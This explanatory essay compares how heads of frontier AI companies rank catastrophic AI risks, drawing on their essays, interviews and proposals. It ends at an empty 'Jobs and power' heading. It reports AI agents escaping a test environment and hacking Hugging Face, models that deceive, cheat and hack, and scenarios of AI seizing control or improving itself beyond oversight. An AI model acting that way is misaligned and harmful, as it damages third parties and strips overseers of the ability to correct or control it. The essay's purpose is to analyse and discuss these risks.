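# Which AI catastrophes company leaders warn about and which they play down

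## The companies, the risks and how emphasis is judged

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The heads of five companies that build them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all say publicly that advanced AI carries serious dangers, but they put different dangers first. Their emphasis matters because governments listen to them. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took their warnings to world leaders and urged them to cooperate on governing AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026).

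### Five companies and how they earn money

OpenAI, led by Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It sells subscriptions and API access, which lets other companies' software use its models for a fee. Anthropic, led by Amodei, sells its Claude models in the same two ways but depends more on heavy business use. In the first nine months of 2026, its usage-based revenue grew by $24.2 billion and its subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so Amodei now speaks as the head of a public company.

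Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Its parent company earns most of its money from advertising and a growing share from renting out computing power. Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg, earns almost all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. It has released many of its models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them, so a law against such releases would hurt Meta more than it would hurt companies that keep their models on their own servers. Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok and sells subscriptions and API access to it. It merged with the social network X in 2025 and now belongs to SpaceX, which Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, calls a "rocket-and-AI company".

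The companies also earn money from government work. The US Defense Department awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025, though Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over the terms of military use, as Moran reports. Google owns around 13% of its rival Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, so Hassabis's employer profits when Amodei's company does.

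### The extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and place that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three of the five leaders, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that they were among more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed by its release. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

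The same release said that no leaders from Meta had signed. Musk had not signed either, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, although the Center's list includes two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk's missing signature does not mean he worried less than the others. Two months earlier he had signed an open letter with a much stronger demand, a six-month halt to the development of more powerful systems. Altman criticized that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Musk calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

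The 2023 sentence is a useful baseline because it records what Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all accepted. It cannot be used to rank risks, because it gives an outcome but no cause. One signer may have had an engineered virus in mind and another a machine takeover. Signing also committed nobody to anything, and Meyer suspected that this was part of the appeal for company leaders, since the wording made their technology look powerful and left their options open. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a more innocent explanation that is compatible with Meyer's. He said that in a longer text the core message can get lost and people may object to small details.

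### Six risks

In the bioweapon scenario, a person with little training in biology asks an AI model for help at every step, makes a contagious pathogen and releases it. This is a case of misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. The AI's contribution is usually measured as uplift, which is how much AI raises the person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with other available means, such as textbooks and search engines. A model that only repeats information found in a library provides almost no uplift.

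Leaders who warn of cyberattacks may mean attacks by people using AI or attacks by the AI itself. In the first case, criminals or a hostile state use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to attack hospitals and power grids, and the agents break in faster than defenders can repair the weak points. As an example of the second, ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm, while trying to complete the test. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Amodei has projected from that incident that a more capable swarm could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

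Loss of control, which some executives call "autonomy risk", means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. In the worst case, the systems take over vital infrastructure and kill millions of people or everyone. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can lead to loss of control, but engineers who notice it in time can correct the model or shut it down. Many of the warnings center on recursive self-improvement, the prospect that AI systems will build better AI systems in a cycle too fast for people to supervise.

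Power concentration requires AI that obeys its operators. A government, company or individual uses it for surveillance, propaganda and weapons until nobody else can challenge them, and their dominance lasts. Better methods for keeping AI under its operators' control would not prevent this and could help whoever is trying to seize power.

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than is safe because rivals might get there first. For example, a company might find a worrying behavior in a new model but release it anyway because a competitor will launch within weeks. Racing doesn't kill people directly, but it makes the other catastrophes more likely. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describing every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally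 slow" down. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but a company that slows alone falls behind and barely reduces the danger.

In the mass job loss scenario, AI does most office work within a few years, more cheaply than people. Those who lose their jobs cannot find others quickly enough, and the gains go to the owners of the technology. People disagree about whether this counts as a catastrophe, because no one is misusing the AI and it is working as its makers intended.

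These six leave out a good deal. Meyer complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from propaganda and bias, harms already under way, and the 272 experts in a survey that Rai describes placed false information among the five most severe AI risks for 2025 to 2030. Differing terms are another difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts the AI risks that large companies mention in their documents. It combines bioweapons and cyberattacks in one category and uses "competitive dynamics" for racing and "power centralization" for power concentration.

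### Signs of emphasis

Leaders emphasize a risk when they raise it unprompted, rank it high, or back it with a policy demand, money or a costly company decision. The amount of space they give it is a weaker sign, and all of these signs can mislead.

The writer of an essay chooses every topic in it, but on a podcast the host chooses most of the topics. An executive's answer to a host's question about unemployment therefore doesn't show that he would have raised the subject unprompted. If he returns to it after the host has moved on, that is stronger evidence that it concerns him.

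Ranking is clearest when a leader does it openly. Altman did so before the UN Security Council, where, according to Rai's summary, he identified loss of human control and concentration of power as two major risks. A numbered list is harder to interpret. Amodei numbers five risks in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but warns that he does not mean to convey even how likely they are. The order may follow the logic of the argument, or the author may have put the easiest point first.

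The space a leader gives a risk has to be measured as a share of the whole text or speech, because a very long essay will mention more risks than a ten-minute speech, whatever the leaders believe. Length also doesn't always show concern, since a long passage may argue that a danger is smaller than others suppose.

Demands and costs are the hardest signs to fake. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He also asked that the US government gain the power to halt development temporarily. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push on security. Either decision is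 better evidence of concern than a signature on the one-sentence statement of 2023, although outsiders cannot check how much of a delay would have happened anyway. A demand can also fall mostly on other people. In the same November essay, Amodei supported three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips, a policy whose direct costs fall on chip sellers and foreign buyers. When the signs conflict, a cost that the company itself bears deserves the most weight and a word count the least.

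### Denial, reassurance and omission

Downplaying a risk means calling it unlikely or manageable, or leaving it out where comparable leaders name it. It takes three forms.

Denial is the easiest to recognize. In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all voiced alarm, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the worries were "made up" (Martindale, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, 2026). Two months later Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in Amodei's company, Anthropic (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). None of the five leaders goes as far as Huang in dismissing AI danger in general. When they deny a risk, it is usually one particular scenario.

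Reassurance is more common. The speaker grants that the danger exists but says that people can manage it, and often that his own company is doing so. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Anews reports, Amodei spoke of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, said that Anthropic discusses such risks "because we think they are avoidable", and promised to take as long as safety required. He both emphasized the risks and reassured buyers of the shares. Reassurance is not dishonest in itself and may be correct. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the speaker offers a reason that others can check, such as a test result or an outside audit, or only a promise.

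Omission is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison. If Altman names power concentration and another leader, speaking at similar length on a similar occasion, does not mention it, the omission is worth noting. An omission from a news summary is much weaker evidence, because the reporter may have left the subject out. For example, racing does not appear in Anews' paraphrase of Amodei's remarks on the listing, though he had published a whole essay on it two months earlier.

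### Limits of public statements

Interviewers choose many of the topics, and journalists then choose which answers to report. Rai's November 2026 overview, for instance, is mainly about hacking and misuse. A reader who knew the leaders only from that article would think cyberattacks were the main concern of nearly all of them.

The meaning of "risk" depends on the audience. When leaders address legislators or the Security Council, it means harm to the public, while in a company's annual filing it means harm to the company. Earlier research, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that US companies wrote mainly about legal and competitive risks in these filings. A leader who warns senators about human extinction and shareholders about lawsuits may therefore have the same beliefs in both cases.

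Timing can distort a comparison too. The Hugging Face attack made cyberattacks an obvious subject for every executive in the second half of 2026, so an essay from January and an interview from November may differ because of the date rather than the speaker.

Silence is the weakest evidence of all. Saeri and colleagues call disclosure "an imperfect proxy": a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it without managing it. Their search for statements shows how much work a claim of silence requires. They collected 539 documents from 200 large companies, had people check every classification, and emailed the companies they could reach to ask for corrections, and they still concede that they may have missed some documents. (OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the sample, which covered only companies already on the stock market in December 2025.)

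The fairest way to compare leaders is to use the same kinds of text for each. A long essay or manifesto shows what a leader chooses to say without interruption. Testimony or a speech to a public body shows what he wants governments to hear, and a knowingly false statement in testimony to the US Congress can be a crime. In a long interview he has less time to polish his answers. A regulatory submission, usually written by the company's policy staff, sets out the rules the company wants or opposes. The record is uneven because Musk makes many of his statements in podcasts and short posts on X, while Amodei writes long essays. The sections that follow use the phrase "rarely mentions" only where somebody has checked a set of the leader's texts for the risk in question.

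## How Dario Amodei and Anthropic rank the risks

Amodei published at least four long essays on AI risk and policy in 2026. The first and longest, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on January 26. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The warnings are more useful for comparing Amodei with other leaders, because he explains how he arrives at each one.

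### Five dangers from one thought experiment

Amodei is worried about "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works through a computer, as a remote employee would. It carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without help, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

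He then takes the phrase literally. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appeared, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten steps for every one that other countries take. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? Amodei gives five answers:

1. **Autonomy risks.** The country may have hostile aims of its own and the means to dominate the world.
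2. **Misuse for destruction.** The country follows instructions, and terrorists hire some of its geniuses.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company controls the whole country and uses it against everybody else.
4. **Economic disruption.** The country is peaceful, but it works so well that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth.
5. **Indirect effects.** The country's inventions change the world so fast that societies become unstable.

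Amodei calls loss of control autonomy risk, and his category of misuse for seizing power corresponds to power concentration. He does not list cyberattacks as a separate numbered risk but covers them briefly under misuse for destruction. Racing is not a numbered risk either, although he writes at the end of the essay that AI is so valuable that it is very hard for civilization to restrain it at all.

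### Why the numbers are not a ranking

In each chapter, Amodei asks what could still go wrong if people had dealt with the earlier dangers. He begins the chapter on destruction by supposing that engineers have solved the autonomy problem and that the geniuses do what people ask. He begins the economic chapter by setting aside all three security risks, and he calls the last chapter a catchall for "unknown unknowns". This numbering would make sense even if he thought autonomy the least likely of the five risks.

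Amodei's clearest comparison between chapters does not match the numbers. After a long discussion of terrorists and disturbed loners, he writes that people should worry "likely substantially more so" about the use of AI to seize power. He fears this could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship, and he says that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him. His list of dangerous actors starts with the Chinese Communist Party and also includes AI companies.

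Amodei explains in a footnote why he fears small groups in one chapter and large ones in the next. To seize power, one actor must become stronger than everyone else, so the danger comes from the most powerful actors. Destruction only requires that attacking be much easier than defending, in which case the danger comes from the most numerous actors, individuals and small groups.

Amodei does not directly compare the dangers of AI autonomy and the seizure of power, so it is less clear how he ranks them. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" and says he is optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, public disclosure and laws can deal with it. He is less hopeful about the least responsible companies, which he believes also lobby hardest against regulation.

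Ordinary people lose power in three of the five chapters of Amodei's January essay. In the autonomy chapter they lose it to AI, and in the third chapter to governments. In the economic chapter they lose it to the very rich, because democracy depends on the economy needing its citizens, and a government that no longer needs their work can ignore them. For scale, Amodei cites John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune came to about 2% of US economic output. Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share. Judged by how often it recurs, power concentration is the essay's strongest theme, though it is only third in its list of risks.

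### Why biology ranks above cyberattacks

Amodei writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about" among the ways people could misuse AI for destruction, because a biological attack could kill millions of people and is very hard to defend against. He argues that AI could give a virologist's skills to people who want to kill but lack the ability. Once released, a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and organize treatment for very large numbers of people.

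Amodei gives cyberattacks a single paragraph and ranks them lower for two reasons. He says they are much less likely to kill people, and certainly not on the scale of a pandemic. He also thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers if they invest enough.

When Amodei made this ranking, he acknowledged that criminals and states had already used AI for cyberattacks, including large-scale espionage, and that no known use of AI in a violent attack had involved biology. He was therefore ranking by how bad the worst case would be, since ranking by harm already done would have put cyberattacks first.

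Amodei concedes in another footnote that the second reason also has a limit. Defenders can keep up only if their AI is about as good as the attackers'. If one country had the most powerful AI in the world, others could not protect their computers from it. He therefore worries much less about a criminal's cyberattack than about a dominant state using the same techniques, which he discusses in the chapter on seizing power.

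Anthropic also spends money to reduce the biological risk. It runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to bioweapons. According to Amodei, these account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which lowers the company's profit margins. He worries that other companies could save money by switching such classifiers off, since they aren't required to use them.

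### The order of arrival

In June, Amodei gave a different order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, starting with cyber risks. By his account, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he wrote that the "cyber risks that Mythos-class models present will not be the last". He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and thought serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

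In the June list, cyberattacks had moved from a side remark to first place, and autonomy had moved from first to last. But Amodei ordered that list by when he expected the dangers to arrive, not by severity. A footnote shows that his view of severity had not changed, though the main text alone could suggest that he had changed his mind about biology. In the footnote, he writes that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much greater.

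Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. Because he considered the risks "clearly here", Amodei now asked for binding rules modeled on aviation safety, including outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes and need stricter rules.

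The four tests do not cover the seizure of power, even though Amodei had said in January that it deserved more worry than attacks by small groups. The June essay addresses it in separate chapters on civil liberties and on the lead of democracies over dictatorships, with proposals such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. Leaving it out of the tests makes sense, because a test can measure whether a model helps someone make a virus but cannot predict who will control the model in five years. Amodei's fear of concentrated power also extends to the regulator, and he wanted the government's power to block a model limited to the four tested risks, with protection against political favoritism.

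Economic disruption ranked higher in June than its fourth place in January would suggest. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job displacement along with the essay. Amodei said the company intended to back both with substantial money.

### Loss of control moves to the front

By September, Amodei (2026) was listing "losing control of AI systems" first among the risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed by misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, then serious economic disruption. He added that a commercial race to the bottom could make all of them worse. Both of his reasons for slowing down concern AI that people may fail to control, which supports that order.

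The first reason is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thought was starting to happen across the industry. He wrote that it was the main cause of AI advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that the outcome depended on how misaligned and how capable the agents were. He said that more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe, and that capability was rising quickly. He did not treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

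This argument joins two categories that Amodei had kept apart in January, because the takeover of the internet he now feared would be a cyberattack caused by a loss of control. The argument also weakens his second reason for ranking cyberattacks low, since a swarm that permanently held the internet would have beaten the defenders. His first reason still holds, because he measured the damage in hundreds of billions of dollars, not in deaths.

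His view of slowing down also changed. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He explained that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

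Amodei's September list of risks did not include authoritarian governments, but they limit how far he is willing to slow AI development. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes a later passage in which he says that democracies must keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He did become more open to agreements with those governments. In January he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI and thought it had some chance of success only in the narrow area of biological weapons. The September plan, according to ABC Color's *Director ejecutivo de Anthropic pide desaceleración inmediata* (2026), includes verifiable limits on military uses of biology and on the speed at which AI improves itself.

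Amodei gave recursive self-improvement still more weight in November. In January he had raised it mainly to explain why powerful AI might come soon and why a dictatorship that got such AI first might keep its lead. In June automated research was one of the four risks to test for. On November 30 he proposed a separate rule for it, under which Congress would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, The Business Times reports. The outside audits he proposed in the same essay would focus on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

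Anthropic delayed its next model to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment. The company is therefore willing to delay a model to reduce the risks of theft and loss of control. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

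There are reasons to discount this evidence. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus. Nobody outside the company ever saw the original start date. Anthropic is also trying out a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. WPXI also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate fits Amodei's description of the danger and means that his own company was contributing to it.

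### His odds of catastrophe

Amodei has estimated the chance of a catastrophe at least twice. In October 2023 he said on the Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization was 10 to 25%. At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Amodei's 2023 figure combined the risks of models going wrong by themselves, people or states misusing them, AI setting off conflicts, and societies failing to cope. It is therefore higher than his estimate for AI takeover alone would be. It is not an estimate of human extinction, so comparing it with another researcher's estimate for extinction alone would make Amodei look more pessimistic than he is. It also doesn't show how he ranks these risks, because he did not divide it among them.

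Amodei's 2026 essays warn about the likelihood of disaster but discourage putting a fixed number on it. In January he wrote that the odds of overcoming the risks were good if people acted decisively and carefully. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small", though never zero.

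The two positions are compatible, because someone can believe that good choices would make the danger very small and still put the chance that people will choose badly at 25%. But they are not equally reassuring. The earlier figures are forecasts, while the November statement describes what is achievable. Amodei published that statement 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Because it depends on everyone making the right choices, a bad outcome could not easily prove it wrong.

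### The case for warning in public

Amodei wrote in June that many people in the AI industry see public hostility as an image problem and think AI needs "better marketing". He rejected this view completely. He thinks people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that their concern, when companies are open about those risks, is democratic accountability working as it should. He said he had warned about jobs to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt, and that he did not want to be a "prophet of doom". In September he went further and accused his own industry of lying. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline, "For too long the industry lied", from the interview.

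Critics suspect that the warnings also serve the company. Quartz read the January essay partly as a positioning statement by the head of a leading laboratory, and Tech Trenches compared the November essay to a song its author had heard since 2019. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, but index funds had to buy them at the same time, so the essay's effect on the price is unknown.

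Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, made the opposite complaint. According to ABC Color, he wrote that many senior executives and researchers tone down their statements to the press to seem sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear. He named nobody, so it is unclear whether he meant Amodei. If he is right, public essays and interviews understate how worried company leaders are about the worst outcomes, and a calm statement may not reflect a low estimate of the risk.

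### Other voices at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety staff speak more bluntly about extinction than Amodei does. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at the company, wrote in September that he and his colleagues sincerely believe AI could kill all humans, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain* (2026). Joe Benton, who left one of its safety teams the same month, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition", as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports. Amodei described several ways a model might come to want to exterminate humanity in January, but in September he used the example of damage to the internet to make his case. Legislators can believe that more easily, and it happened on a small scale in July.

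Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, stresses how strange AI systems are. In an October 2025 speech that he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he compared AI to a real and mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine, and said he was deeply afraid. He was concerned that companies grow these systems without fully understanding them and that AI was starting to help design its successors. Amodei did not make the second concern central until September 2026.

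Amodei has been criticized for saying too little about people voluntarily handing control to AI. In November, Axios reported criticism of him from executives at rival companies, who warn against letting AI run society. He answered on X on November 25 that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he said that machines should not govern people, however efficient they are, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also accused some rivals of "vibes-based" positioning that changes nothing in their products. Tahiti Infos notes that he did not say where the limit on self-improvement should lie or address his earlier remarks. In late 2024, for instance, he predicted that AIs would give orders to humans. In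 his essays, loss of control mostly means AI acting against people's wishes, and he gives far less attention to a gradual, willing handover.

### What he treats briefly or rejects

In January, Amodei comes closest to that subject in the chapter on indirect effects, the loosest of the five. He imagines people whom an AI watches constantly and tells what to do and say, so that they live good lives without freedom. His other examples include addiction to AI companions, new religions invented by AI, and attempts to make humans more intelligent that also make them unstable. He offers these as illustrations and proposes few specific defenses.

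Amodei gives little space to some harms already under way. In the January essay, he discusses false information mainly as propaganda by rulers, although experts in the survey cited earlier placed it among the most severe risks, and he does not discuss biased algorithms or copyright. He also thinks some public concerns, such as datacenters' water use, are misguided. In June he described hostility to datacenters as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety, though he agreed that AI companies should pay for any increase in energy prices they cause.

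Amodei rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, or even that something will go wrong by default. He thinks the theoretical argument that powerful AI must seek power rests on untested assumptions about how training shapes a model. He also rejects the opposite view, that AI trained to obey people cannot become dangerous, and calls it absurd to say there is nothing to worry about. The events of 2026 made him want to slow down but did not convince him that the pessimists were right. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

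## The two risks Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind name

Amodei lists five dangers, but Demis Hassabis usually names two. People with bad intentions may use AI to do harm, and increasingly autonomous AI systems may escape their developers' control. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations.

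### Two buckets of risk

Hassabis gave his fullest account of the risks in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview for TIME magazine's list of influential people. Asked for the worst case, he described "two main buckets of risk", misuse and "AGI risk itself". He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with all the cognitive abilities that humans have.

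Hassabis warns about misuse because the same AI system can be used to help or harm people. A model that finds cures could find toxins if somebody reversed its goal. He said the people who might do this range from individuals to "rogue nations". Society has to give doctors and scientists access to the technology while keeping it from everyone who would abuse it, which he called "a really hard conundrum".

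Loss of control could happen even if every user meant well. As AI becomes more autonomous, developers will have to understand what their systems are doing and build guardrails that a very capable, self-improving system cannot change.

Separating the two dangers is useful because they need different remedies. Restricting access would not stop a model from deceiving its own developers, and a perfectly obedient model would still help a terrorist who got hold of it. But Hassabis also told Perrigo that if people handle both dangers well, "we'll end up in this amazing future". That goes too far, because it leaves out disasters in which the AI obeys and its operators are neither terrorists nor rogue states. In another interview, quoted by Windows Central, he spoke more carefully of "at least two risks".

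Hassabis won't estimate how likely loss of control is. He told Perrigo that winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, disagree about it, which suggested to him that nobody knows enough to put a number on the risk. He thought there was some evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic people expected, but he still saw "significant risk". He also placed the right answer "somewhere in the middle", but disagreement among experts doesn't support that. It shows that the risk is uncertain, and an uncertain risk can turn out to be very large.

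### From Paris to Dublin

Hassabis had already named both dangers in October 2023, when he told The Guardian that AI might make it easy to create bioweapons and that a superintelligent system might go rogue, according to Futurism's *Google AI Boss Says AI Is an Existential Threat to Humankind*. He compared the risks to climate change and said the world must not be as slow to respond to them.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis linked the two risks. He said that companies will build powerful AI agents because they are useful, and that those agents will also be more powerful "in the wrong hands", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In June, at a festival in London, he named misuse and a lack of guardrails on autonomous systems. Eadicicco and Stewart (2025) reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that misuse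 concerned him most. He again put misuse first in a Bloomberg interview at a summit in India in early 2026. He described loss of control mildly, saying that more independent systems might do "things that maybe we didn't intend", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis ordered the dangers by when he expected them. He wrote that frontier models already challenged cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge", and that keeping control of self-improving systems was a task "on the horizon". He still put misuse before loss of control, but now divided misuse into cyber, nuclear and biological threats. In an Axios interview published the same day, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*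 (2026), he said that open-source models could have all these dangerous capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's reach.

On October 14, Hassabis told an AI summit in Dublin that recent hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026). He said the incidents had not been major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", but that such incidents could become major in the next year or two. He wanted the industry to adopt security practices like those used in biology and the nuclear sector.

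In July, Hassabis treated controlling autonomous systems as a future problem. Three months later, he was discussing agents that had already broken into company networks. His tone stayed calm, though, and unlike Amodei, he gave no scenario or damage figure.

Hassabis made the Dublin remarks amid a run of AI hacking incidents, so they are weak evidence that he now ranks loss of control first. He had also called AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in the July interview with Axios. The interview took place two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

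His forecast for AGI has changed more clearly. In December 2025 he thought it might be five to 10 years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also admitted that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His shorter forecast would also justify greater urgency.

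### Racing and the pace he would prefer

Hassabis often talks about racing but doesn't count it as a third risk. At the Paris summit he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis began with the lack of international standards and of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers, rather than with either of his two risks.

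In a conversation at Stanford University, Hassabis called the collective action problem among the leading companies a prisoners' dilemma, in which whoever breaks ranks gains an advantage (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He described a "double race" because the United States and China are also competing.

Hassabis said that if the choice had been his, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best researchers could check each step together. AGI might then have arrived 10 years later, and specialized systems like AlphaFold could have helped to cure diseases in the meantime. In his account, chatbots ended that plan because they turned general AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money.

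His wish for a slower pace is consistent with this. The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* reports that when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would welcome a slowdown, he said "a slightly slower pace" might be good. Around the same time, he told Albergotti that shortages of parts such as memory chips might be welcome if they slowed AI down (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). In his July essay he proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that in September he called the direction of Amodei's plan to slow down "correct".

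Hassabis has changed his mind about where cooperation should begin. In Paris he said that rules had to be international, or nations would compete. In July 2026 he wanted the United States to start alone and hoped others would follow. He still wants other governments involved, and on December 1 he publicly supported the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI governance, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

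Hassabis treats racing as the reason companies may fail to deal with misuse and loss of control, much as Amodei did in September. He is therefore not playing racing down when he leaves it out of his two named risks.

### Jobs and power

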